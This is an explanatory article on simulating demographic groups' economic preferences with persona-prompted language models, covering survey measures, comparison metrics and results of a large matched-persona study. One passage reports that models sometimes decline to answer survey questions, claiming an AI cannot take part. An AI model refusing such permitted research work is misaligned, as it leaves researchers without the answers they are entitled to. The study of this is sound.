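# Simulating the economic preferences of demographic groups with persona-prompted language models

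## What is being simulated, and how is it done?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any text a user gives it. Social scientists have begun to use these models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They instruct a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old man in rural Kenya, ask it questions about money and other people, and compare its answers with those of real Kenyans of that age. This instruction is called a persona prompt. A simulated respondent is one run of a model under one persona prompt, treated as one participant in a survey or game.

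These researchers want to reproduce economic preferences, the stable dispositions that guide a person's choices about risk, waiting and other people. To judge a simulation, they need real people's answers, and the broadest set comes from the Global Preference Survey (GPS). *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports GPS answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries, collected through the 2012 round of the Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey with nationally representative samples.

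### Six preferences, and how to ask about them

The table gives one shortened GPS question for each preference, with the German amounts. Interviewers in other countries used local amounts equal to the same share of the median income.

| Preference | Meaning | One GPS question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Accepting an uncertain outcome for the chance of a better one | €160 for sure, or an even chance of €300 or nothing? |
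| Patience | Giving something up now in order to have more later | €100 today, or €154 in 12 months? |
| Altruism | Giving without expecting anything back | You unexpectedly receive €1,000. How much do you donate to a good cause? |
| Positive reciprocity | Repaying kindness | A stranger spends €20 taking you to your destination and refuses money. Which thank-you gift do you give, from none to one worth €30? |
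| Negative reciprocity | Punishing unfairness, even at a cost | How willing are you, from 0 to 10, to punish someone who treats you unfairly if it may cost you something? |
| Trust | Expecting other people to mean well | How well, from 0 to 10, does this describe you: "I assume that people have only the best intentions"? |

The money questions on risk and patience each open a series of five. As Falk and colleagues set out in their online appendix, a respondent who takes the €100 today next hears an offer of €185 in 12 months, while one who prefers to wait hears €125. Five answers place the respondent on one of 32 levels. In the risk series the sure sum drops to €80 for someone who took it and climbs to €240 for someone who gambled. (The draw is worth €150 on average, so taking €160 at the start is no sign of timidity. The information lies in where a person switches.)

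For most preferences, the researchers combined a concrete scenario with a self-rating from 0 to 10. To choose the questions, they had 409 German undergraduates take part in laboratory experiments for real money and then answer a long list of candidate questions, roughly 30 for each preference according to the Global Preferences Survey website. They kept the questions that jointly best predicted the paid behaviour and used the same data to set the weights. The series of money questions makes up 71% of the patience score but only about half of the risk score. Anyone rebuilding the altruism score will find the larger weight, 0.635, attached to the donation in the published article but to the self-rating in the appendix.

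A single statement measures trust, which Falk and colleagues concede is at least partly a belief about others rather than a preference. They include it because so many economic transactions depend on trust.

Other researchers measure the same dispositions with games for money. Four of them recur in work with language models.

- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player. The second player has no say, so economists read the gift as a sign of altruism.
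- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, which makes turning down a low offer a form of costly punishment.
- In the trust game, one player sends any part of a sum to a second player, and the experimenter multiplies it on the way, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back, so the first transfer indicates trust and the second positive reciprocity.
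- In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. The multiplier is greater than one but smaller than the number of players, so the group earns most when everyone pays in, while each member earns most by paying nothing.

A move in a game can reflect both a preference and a guess about the other player. Someone who offers half in the ultimatum game may be generous or may fear rejection. The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, so researchers often run both games.

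### What real people answered

Falk and colleagues scaled each preference so that its world average is zero and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is one. Differences between groups are therefore expressed as fractions of the spread among individuals.

Average preferences differ a good deal between countries. The ten most patient populations all live in Western Europe or in the English-speaking countries that Europeans settled, and the ten most risk-tolerant all live in Africa or the Middle East. But preferences vary far more within countries than between them. Nationality accounts for about a tenth of the variation among individuals, as the second column below shows. The other two columns show differences with country and age held constant. One gives the average difference between women and men, and the other gives the difference associated with one extra point of agreement,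 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the statement "I am good at math", which the survey uses as a rough proxy for cognitive ability.

| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Women minus men | One more point in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 9.0% | −0.17 | +0.046 |
| Patience | 13.5% | −0.06 | +0.028 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | +0.10 | +0.044 |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | +0.05 | +0.038 |
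| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | −0.13 | +0.040 |
| Trust | 8.2% | +0.07 | +0.056 |

These numbers are small. Even for risk-taking, which shows the largest sex difference, men's and women's scores overlap heavily. If scores followed a bell curve, a random woman would be more willing to take risks than a random man about 45% of the time. Part of the variation within countries is noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Falk and colleagues judge that correcting for this would raise the share of variation that lies between countries, but not above half.

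Some of these patterns are more consistent across countries than others. Women are less willing than men to take risks in 95% of countries, but less patient in only 68%. The country estimates for patience range from 0.29 standard deviations below men in Austria to 0.27 above them in Afghanistan. Willingness to take risks declines with age in both richer and poorer countries. Patience peaks in middle age in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and simply declines with age elsewhere. A model that reproduces the world averages could therefore still be wrong about people in a particular country, such as Austria or Afghanistan.

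### From a survey record to a simulated respondent

Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person whose behaviour they deduce from the resources and preferences they assign. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed using language models in the same way and called the result *Homo silicus*. His first draft relied on versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) redoes the work with dozens of later models. (Horton advises Anthropic, which develops such models, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.) Also in 2023, *Out of One, Many*, by Lisa Argyle and co-authors, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys and called the resulting sets of answers silicon samples.

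The two lines of work differ in what goes into the prompt. Horton and colleagues often include the attitude itself. They tell a model that it is a socialist, or that it cares only about equality, and find that it disapproves of price rises or picks the equal split. This shows that the model can follow an instruction and work out what it implies. Research on demographic groups follows Argyle's approach, in which the prompt describes who the person is and the model must infer the preference from what it has learned about such people.

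Suppose that the survey file contains a woman of 52 from Andalusia who gives herself 3 out of 10 for mathematics. A persona prompt for her could run:

> You are a 52-year-old woman. You live in Andalusia, Spain, and you are not very good at mathematics. Someone is interviewing you for a survey. Choose as you would for yourself, and reply only with the number of your option.

The researcher's program sends this text to the model with one question, such as the choice between €160 and the draw, and stores the reply. It then sends a new request with the same persona and the next question. In the risk and patience series, the program uses the last choice to set the next amount.

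Each request starts afresh, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. As a result, preferences can be correlated across simulated respondents only to the extent that the personas produce the correlation. Among real people in the same country, for example, altruism and positive reciprocity have a correlation of 0.33 in the GPS.

Under this plan, a complete GPS interview takes 20 requests. The 2026 preprint *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (the virtual GPS) created one persona for each of about 70,000 real respondents and ran them all on eight model versions, for a total of about eleven million requests.

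The answers can be hard to extract. Models often embed the chosen option in an explanation, so the virtual GPS team used a second model to extract it. Models sometimes also decline to answer, on the ground that an AI cannot take part in surveys. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments and found that only four reported the share of unusable answers. Extraction errors are easy to miss. In the first round of the virtual GPS, in August 2024, the script treated every self-rating of 0 as a missing answer and asked GPT-4o mini again until it gave a different number, which removed the lowest point of the scale. The team corrected the script for the later rounds.

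The researcher then computes each simulated respondent's scores with the GPS weights, averages them by group, such as women or Spaniards, and compares the averages with the human ones. Copying personas from real respondents helps here, because the simulated sample then has the same mix of ages and regions as the human one. Some studies invent their personas instead. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate 400 personas of people who might ask financial questions, spread evenly over sex and age group. Such personas can show whether a model treats men and women differently, but their individual answers can't be checked because they don't correspond to real people.

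### Choices along the way

A researcher can only use the traits that the human survey recorded, and a trait left out of the prompt can have no direct effect. If the prompt omits income, a difference between rich and poor can arise only indirectly, for instance through the persona's region. In a July 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found that personas such as an occupation shifted the models' preferences in games but did not change how consistent the models were from one budget decision to the next.

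Researchers must also choose the language of the prompt, and the local language is not always the better choice. Real respondents heard the questions in it, but a model has usually seen much more English. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), both models strayed further from the real lottery choices of respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong when prompted in Chinese than in English.

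The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and at temperature *T* the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the sure payment and 40% to the draw. Out of 1,000 identical personas, about 600 will take the sure payment at a temperature of 1, about 690 at 0.5, and all 1,000 at 0. A low setting makes a study easier to repeat, but it erases disagreement represented in the model's probabilities. Of the 12 experiments in the review by Wang and colleagues, three used 0 and five used 1. Even a high setting does not guarantee variety. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to judge price rises at a temperature of 1, with 100 answers for each combination of political label and price. In about half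 of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

Finally, the researcher chooses between a base model and a chat-tuned one. A base model has only learned to continue text, so the researcher has to write the beginning of a document for it to complete, perhaps an interview with the woman from Andalusia. A chat-tuned model has had further training in following instructions and being helpful, so it can be given a persona prompt directly and mostly returns an answer in the requested form. All four models in the tests by Wang and colleagues were chat-tuned. The risk is that this training also affects the answers a model gives in a role, so it may portray a Spaniard as considerate whether or not the real person is.

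### Why anyone wants this

Surveys take a lot of time and money. The GPS questions took seven to eight minutes of each interview, or about 10,000 hours for 80,000 people, and translators had to put every question into the local languages and back. Horton and colleagues report that their simulated experiments took minutes and cost a trivial amount.

Horton and colleagues see pilot studies as the most obvious use of these simulations. Before paying human participants, a researcher can try dozens of wordings, find out which details seem to matter, and produce mock data to help decide how many participants the real study needs. They see simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing, and are explicit that the results still need confirmation from real people.

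A more ambitious use is to simulate populations that researchers seldom reach. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja build "synthetic cultural agents" to stand in for people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and put them through classic behavioural experiments. The savings would be largest for these populations, but so would the risk of undetected error, because, as *Beyond WEIRD* points out, studies of synthetic participants have largely not been designed to test whether those participants can reflect the views of people in non-WEIRD countries.

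The last reason has less to do with research. Companies are starting to hand decisions to software agents built on language models, and Buchanan and Foster, writing about their 2026 preprint on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, argue for first checking whether such agents have consistent preferences at all. An agent that acts for other people also needs a fair idea of those people's preferences. In one experiment for *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose between stocks and bonds on behalf of each of the 400 personas. If such an agent misjudges how a retired woman in Lagos feels about risk, she ends up with an investment she would not have chosen, and the agent's developers, who are mostly unlike her, may have no reason to suspect the mistake.

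## How is a simulated group compared with the real one?

A simulated group can differ from the real one in several ways, and each needs its own measure. For women in Lagos, a simulation may get their average willingness to take risks wrong, or the difference between them and men. The simulated women may be too alike, or the wrong traits may be linked. The simulation may also fail to distinguish cautious women from bold ones.

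A claim that a simulated group matches the real one means little unless it names the measure, because results can differ between measures even within a single study. Researchers often conflate these measures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews studies that check averages, standard deviations, individual correlations or subgroup results, in varying combinations. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 questions by their average answer gave similar orders for simulated and real respondents, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two rankings. For three of four demographic divisions, the simulated respondents also predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. But they agreed with one another far more than real people do.

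### An invented example

In an invented example, equal numbers of women and men play the dictator game with 100 tokens. The real women give 30 on average and the real men 26, with a standard deviation of 22 within each sex. A researcher then runs one persona for each player. The simulated women give 31 on average and the simulated men 27, with a standard deviation of only 5 within each sex. The gap between the real women and men is 0.18 standard deviations, about as large as the sex difference in risk-taking in the GPS.

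| Question | Measure | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the averages match? | Mean gift, women and men | 30 and 26 | 31 and 27 |
| Does the gap between groups match? | Raw gap | 4 | 4 |
| | Standardised gap | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Does the spread within groups match? | Variance (ratio: 0.05) | 484 | 25 |
| Do variables relate in the same way? | Share of variation that sex accounts for | 0.8% | 13.8% |
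| Does each persona match its real counterpart? | Correlation between the two | n/a | 0.03 |

Someone who reads only the first two rows will think the simulation excellent, and someone who reads only the rest will think it useless.

### Averages and gaps

The simplest measure of error is the difference in means, here one token. To compare errors across questions with different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of the real answers. Statisticians call the result Glass's Δ:

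Δ = (simulated mean − real mean) / real standard deviation

For the women this gives 1/22, or about 0.05, which is small. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found an average absolute error of 0.352 across 164 outcomes. They used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 to simulate individual Americans from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions.

The standardised gap, Cohen's *d*, compares two groups within the same data:

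*d* = (mean of women − mean of men) / standard deviation within the groups

When the two groups have different standard deviations, the gap is divided by a pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is the square root of their average variance. In the example, both gaps are four tokens, but *d* is 4/22 = 0.18 for real people and 4/5 = 0.8 for simulated ones.

The simulation correctly predicts how much more women give than men on average, which is useful to a charity estimating donations. But it greatly overstates how much a person's sex reveals about their generosity, because the simulated gifts vary too little. If gifts were normally distributed, a random real woman would give more than a random real man 55% of the time, compared with 71% among the simulated players. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its own data can therefore exaggerate the sex difference even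 when the model has misjudged only the spread. Dividing both gaps by the real standard deviation avoids this but hides the missing variation, so it seems safer to report the raw gap and the variance ratio together.

Some comparisons consider only the direction of a group gap. The virtual GPS team counts a gap as consistent if the 95% confidence intervals of the real and the simulated *d* both include zero, or if both exclude zero and the gaps have the same sign. This rule does not detect caricature, because a real gap of 0.18 and a simulated one of 0.8 can count as consistent.

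### Spread and shape

To measure flattening, researchers divide the variance of the simulated answers by the variance of the real answers from the same group. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. In the example, the ratio is 5²/22² = 25/484, or about 0.05. Many papers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is 5/22, or about 0.23, in the example. This makes the same flattening look less severe, so it matters which ratio a paper uses.

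It doesn't mean that the answers are right. If half the players give nothing and the other half give 50, the mean is 25 and so is the standard deviation. A simulation could match both numbers with gifts scattered widely around 25 and miss the fact that there are two kinds of player. To catch this, one needs a distance between whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance, which some papers call the earth mover's distance, is the most natural choice for amounts and ratings. For two samples of equal size *n*, sort each from lowest to highest, pair the answers by rank, and average the differences:

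*W* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *y*₍ᵢ₎|

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th lowest real answer and *y*₍ᵢ₎ the *i*-th lowest simulated one. If three real women give 0, 30 and 60 tokens and three simulated women give 26, 31 and 36, the averages differ by one token. The paired differences are 26, 1 and 24, so *W* is 17, which means the simulated gifts would have to change by 17 tokens on average to match the real ones.

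Options with no natural order, such as charities, have no distances between them, so researchers compare the share of each group that chose each option. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) applies this measure to survey answers and reports that models reproduce a group's distribution of answers far better than they predict individual answers.

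### Relations between variables

Economists usually want to know more than averages, such as whether patience rises with cognitive ability when age is held constant, or whether generous people are also trusting. To see whether the simulation reproduces these relationships, a researcher runs the same regression on the real and simulated data and compares the coefficients. Each coefficient is the change in the preference associated with a one-unit increase in a trait.

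Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, split this comparison into direction and size. They count the share of coefficients with the same sign, and divide the average absolute size of the simulated coefficients by that of the real ones. A ratio above 1 means that the simulation inflates the relations. To combine both aspects, they use Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. If *x* stands for the real coefficients and *y* for the simulated ones,

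ρ = 2 Cov(*x*, *y*) / [Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²]

If a simulation doubled every coefficient, its ordinary correlation with the real coefficients would be perfect, but the concordance coefficient would be 0.8 (if the coefficients average zero). Adding any constant to the simulated coefficients would lower the concordance further.

Their data came from a South Korean survey of May 2020, in which 1,466 people judged true and false claims about COVID-19. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 of these people and used each to predict the answers of the rest. The versions differed only in how the model delivered its answer. In the first, 11 of 12 correlations between a personal trait and the ability to tell true claims from false ones had the right sign, and the correlations were on average 1.28 times too large. In the second, only six had the right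 sign, as would be expected by chance, and the correlations were half the proper size. The concordance coefficient was 0.85 for the first version and 0.60 for the second. It can be as high as 0.60 with half the signs wrong, presumably because the wrong signs belong mostly to weak correlations, which add little to the formula. The signs and sizes are therefore worth checking as well.

*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) also measures the share of variables that are statistically significant in both regressions or in neither. This measure is easy to overrate because significance depends on the number of respondents, which the researcher can choose freely in a simulation.

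A simulated group can also be compared with the real one by how strongly its members' preferences correlate with each other. Park, Zou and colleagues recruited participants in the summer of 2024 for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Across pairs of attitude questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, these participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.12. In the paper's 2026 revision, the average was 0.36 for personas with only demographic traits, run on Claude Opus 5.5. Knowing one of a simulated person's opinions therefore made it easier to predict their other opinions than it would be for a real person.

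### One persona, one person

If every persona copies a real respondent, the researcher can check them pair by pair. The correlation shows whether people with higher real scores also get higher simulated ones:

*r* = Cov(*x*, *y*) / (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *y*)

Because *r* does not depend on the general level of the answers, researchers often also use the mean absolute error, the average distance between a persona's answer and the real person's. Peng and colleagues turn it into an accuracy score by dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the persona answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

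The paper uses a small example to show how a model's correlation with real answers can improve without its accuracy improving. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one point each time. A model given more information about them predicts 3 and 5. It is still off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order, so the correlation is much higher.

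Accuracy also makes a simulation look better than it is. The next table shows Peng and colleagues' results with the same GPT-4.1 model when they varied the prompt's contents.

| What the prompt contains about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

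The correlation in the second row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. An accuracy of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing that random answers reach 0.63. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a stricter baseline based on how often other respondents gave each answer. This baseline also needs no information about the person.

A correlation can also be calculated either across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues take one question and correlate across people, which shows whether the model can tell people apart. They point out that Park and colleagues instead take one person and correlate across questions. A model that predicts which questions draw high answers from nearly everyone will do well by that method, even if its predictions reflect nothing about the individual. This probably explains two results in the 2026 revision of Park and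 colleagues. Demographic personas reached a correlation of 0.56 on five economic games, yet their average error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.28 from guessing the sample average for everyone.

### How much demographics can tell

Low correlations across people are unavoidable when a persona contains only demographic traits. In the earlier dictator game example, a model that matched the real averages exactly would answer 30 for every woman and 26 for every man, and no prediction based only on a player's sex could do better.

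The overall average is 28, so each group average lies two tokens away from it, and sex contributes a variance of 2² = 4. Differences among people of the same sex contribute 22² = 484. Sex thus accounts for 4/488 of the variation, or 0.8%, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of that share, 0.09. For two groups of equal size and spread, the general formula is

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

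With a standardised gap of 0.18, the correlation can be at most about 0.09. Even with a gap of 0.8, which would be huge for an economic preference, it can reach only 0.37.

The correlation in the example is 0.03 rather than 0.09 because the simulated respondents also vary at random by five tokens, and this variation is unrelated to the real individuals. A simulation with exactly the right averages and the full spread of 22 would copy both groups perfectly, but its correlation would be only about 0.01, so it would be nearly worthless for predicting individuals. The two aims conflict because tuning a model to make the best guess about each person pushes it towards flattening, in which it gives all women the same answer.

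More traits raise the ceiling on the correlation, which equals the square root of the share of variation that the traits explain. Country alone explains between 7% and 13.5% of the variation in the GPS preferences, enough for correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 in a sample that pools all countries. A pooled correlation may therefore reflect only differences between countries, so it is useful to compute the correlation within each country too.

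Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, recommend using human data to estimate how much of the variation personal traits explain before running any simulation. In ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as how offensive a social media post is, personal traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. They explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 American presidential election, but those traits included political attitudes. Personas' success in predicting votes is therefore a poor guide to how well they will predict patience or trust.

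A regression can understate the ceiling, because a simple one ignores combinations of traits. (Perhaps age matters more for men than for women.) Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a more flexible approach. With enough data, one can look up the average answer for each combination of traits, and the error that remains is the smallest that anyone could achieve with those traits. The completeness of a model is then the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

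completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − smallest possible error)

In the example, guessing 28 for everyone gives an average squared error of 488, and the smallest possible error is 484. A model that answers 31 for every woman and 27 for every man has an error of 485, so its completeness is 0.75, even though its correlation with individuals is only 0.09. The simulated players with their random variation of five tokens have an error of 510. Their completeness is negative because they predict individuals worse than guessing 28 for everyone does.

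### People who change their answers

People answer differently when asked again, so even someone who knew everything about a person could not predict their answers perfectly. Park and colleagues had their participants repeat the surveys and games after two weeks. In the games, the second decision differed from the first by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.28 error from guessing the average for everyone.

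They therefore divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / participants' retest accuracy

In the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, personas built from two-hour interviews matched participants' own answers on 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey. When asked again, the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of 0.85, which many people have since quoted as "85% accurate". Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, for a normalised score of 0.33.

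Normalised accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers, can exceed one. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise, at random. Two of their answers agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8/0.68 = 1.18. The model looks better than the person because both answers in the retest vary at random, while only one does in the comparison with the model.

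The same problem arises with correlations. If people's two sets of answers correlate at 0.64, a perfect prediction of their stable preferences would correlate at √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. Dividing by 0.64 would make this 1.25. Spearman's correction, which Park and colleagues use for personality traits in their revision, divides by the square root instead. If the simulated answers also vary from run to run, it takes account of that too:

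corrected *r* = *r* / √(retest correlation of people × rerun correlation of the simulation)

Neither correction removes the limits of demographic personas. Two women of the same age, region and mathematical ability have identical personas, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that a model cannot tell such people apart, however consistent each person is.

### False precision

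A survey of 1,000 real women would estimate their average gift to within about 1.4 tokens, by the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, 1.96 × standard deviation / √*n*. With 35,000 simulated women and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.05 tokens, so the interval around a simulated average of 31 runs from 30.95 to 31.05 and excludes the true value of 30. Flattening makes the problem worse, since a smaller spread gives a narrower interval.

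The formula covers only the luck of the draw. If *b* is the model's systematic error, the expected squared error of the simulated average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers. More respondents reduce the second term and leave the first untouched, because all of them come from the same model and share its errors. In the virtual GPS, with answers collected between August 2024 and October 2025, the country averages from one random half of the simulated respondents correlated at 0.99 with those from the other half. That is slightly higher than for the real survey, and it would be just as high if the models were wrong about every country.

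The same arithmetic applies to gaps between groups. With 35,000 simulated people of each sex, any standardised gap above about 0.015 is statistically significant, even if it is far too small to matter.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes using real data to determine how many simulated answers can go into a confidence interval before the interval misses the human value too often. For yes-or-no questions, this number also indicates how many real respondents the model can replace. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) combines real and simulated answers but gives the simulated ones less weight, so a researcher can choose between using more simulated answers and giving each one more weight.

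A rougher estimate needs only Glass's Δ. The average of *n* real people has an expected squared error of 1/*n* when measured in real standard deviations, so an unlimited number of simulated respondents is about as accurate as 1/Δ² real ones. The simulated women in the example, with an error of one token, are as accurate as 484 real women. The average error of 0.352 that Peng and colleagues found corresponds to about eight people, which they round up to ten.

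## Do personas reproduce differences by sex, age, ability and income?

Simulated groups usually differ by sex, age and mathematical ability in the same direction as real groups, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they do so by income. The broadest test so far, the virtual GPS, published as *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, covers all six preferences and has a real counterpart for every simulated respondent.

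### Seventy thousand matched personas

Each persona in the virtual GPS contains five facts about one real person: age, sex, region, country and self-rated mathematical ability. The researchers also tell the model that it is taking a survey and instruct it to make its own choice and begin its answer with "I will". Apart from one run in English, the persona and questions are in the language of the real interview (42 languages across 74 countries), and the sums of money are in local currency.

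The team translated the English text into the other languages with Google's translation service, and used GPT-4o mini for Dari, which the service did not offer. The simulated respondents therefore received machine translations, while the real respondents had heard human translations.

The simulation omits Morocco and Cambodia, which were in the original survey. Google's service did not support Moroccan Arabic, and too many of the Cambodian answers were unusable in a pilot with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the remaining countries, the team simulated only people who had answered in the most common interview language. This includes all respondents in Brazil and Germany, but only about half in India, 32% in South Africa and 29% in Rwanda. The South African results, for example, therefore represent only one of the country's language communities.

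Seven models were tested, one of them twice. GPT-4o mini was run first, from 7 to 9 August 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 followed in March 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini between 28 April and 6 May. GPT-4o mini was run again in the same period, this time with every prompt in English. GPT-4o was run in mid-September 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 14 September and 4 October. The developers of all seven models have since released stronger ones.

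### Do the right people score higher?

For every country, preference and model version, the team separately ranked the real respondents and their simulated counterparts by score, then correlated the two rankings. Of these correlations, 84.6% were positive, compared with the roughly half expected if the simulated scores were unrelated to the real ones.

| Preference | Share of within-country correlations above zero |
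|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 98.7% |
| Patience | 97.3% |
| Altruism | 92.5% |
| Negative reciprocity | 85.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 83.3% |
| Trust | 50.7% |

Most of these positive correlations are probably tiny. When the team used the simulated scores to predict the real ones, a simulated score one unit higher corresponded to a real score only 0.09 units higher on average. The figure was 0.21 for risk-taking and 0.03 for trust. The average coefficient fell from 0.09 to 0.02 once the team held sex, age and mathematical ability constant, so these three traits account for roughly 78% of the association. This is expected, because the only other information in the persona is where the person lives. The correlations therefore mostly reflect gaps between groups rather than differences among individuals within them.

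Some versions get trust right in most countries and others get it backwards in most countries, so the results for trust only look random. The two groups differ in how they connect trust with mathematics. In the real data, people who rate their mathematics higher are slightly more trusting. The next table gives the change in trust for one more point in mathematics, with sex, age and country held constant.

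| Model version | Change in trust per point in maths | Countries with a positive correlation for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | +0.05 | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.12 | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.08 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.04 | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.01 | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, English prompts | −0.05 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.08 | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.12 | 24.3% |

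The two columns rank the versions in almost the same order. Versions in which higher-ability personas are more trusting match the pattern among real respondents, and versions in which they are less trusting reverse it. GPT-4o mini switches from one pattern to the other when the language changes to English.

Several models portray able people as suspicious, perhaps because much writing connects cleverness with seeing through others. But the positive association between mathematical ability and trust among real respondents may also be partly an artefact of the survey. The GPS measures both by asking how well a statement describes the respondent, on the same scale from 0 to 10. Some people like to choose high numbers, which would make them appear both trusting and good at mathematics. A simulated respondent answers every question in a separate request, so no such habit carries over between answers.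 If this is the explanation, the models fail to reproduce how people fill in surveys, but their picture of how ability relates to trust may not be wrong.

### Do the gaps point the right way?

The team also compared whole groups: women with men, older people with younger ones, and people who rate their mathematics ability higher with people who rate it lower. It judged agreement by comparing confidence intervals, so the direction of a gap mattered but not its size. Each trait has 48 comparisons, one for each of six preferences in each of eight versions. Each cell shows how many of the eight versions agree with the real gap.

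| Trait | Risk-taking | Patience | Negative reciprocity | Positive reciprocity | Altruism | Trust | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 79.2% |
| Mathematical ability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 85.4% |
| Age | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 66.7% |

Overall, 77.1% of the comparisons agree. Counting only the sign of each gap and ignoring statistical significance gives 78.5%, so the choice of rule makes little difference.

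These percentages are less reliable than 48 independent comparisons would be, because each trait has only six real gaps and the eight versions make similar predictions. Across all demographic gaps, the rank correlation between two versions averages 0.815. A shared error can therefore make seven or eight comparisons wrong at once, as happens with positive reciprocity, and a shared lucky guess can make as many right.

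The ranking of the three traits is also misleading. Mathematical ability has the highest agreement, but it is the easiest to get right because people who rate their ability higher score higher on all six preferences. A model that always predicted higher scores for these people would agree in all 48 cases. To test whether the models do better than this simple rule, we can compare the sizes of the real and simulated gaps. For sex and age, gaps that are large in reality tend to be large in the simulation, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. For ability the correlation is −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the models reproduce the direction of the ability gaps but not which gaps are largest.

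Age, by contrast, has the lowest agreement on direction, but the models place the large differences correctly. Most of their errors in direction are on altruism and positive reciprocity.

### Eighteen findings to reproduce

In a stricter test, the team repeated the regressions in which Falk and colleagues related each of six preferences to sex, mathematical ability and age, holding country constant. This gives 18 findings, one for each pairing of a trait with a preference. A finding counts as reproduced if the real and simulated coefficients have the same sign and are both significant at the 10% level, or if neither is significant. Age has two coefficients, one for age and one for its square, to allow for a curved relationship, and both must meet this criterion.

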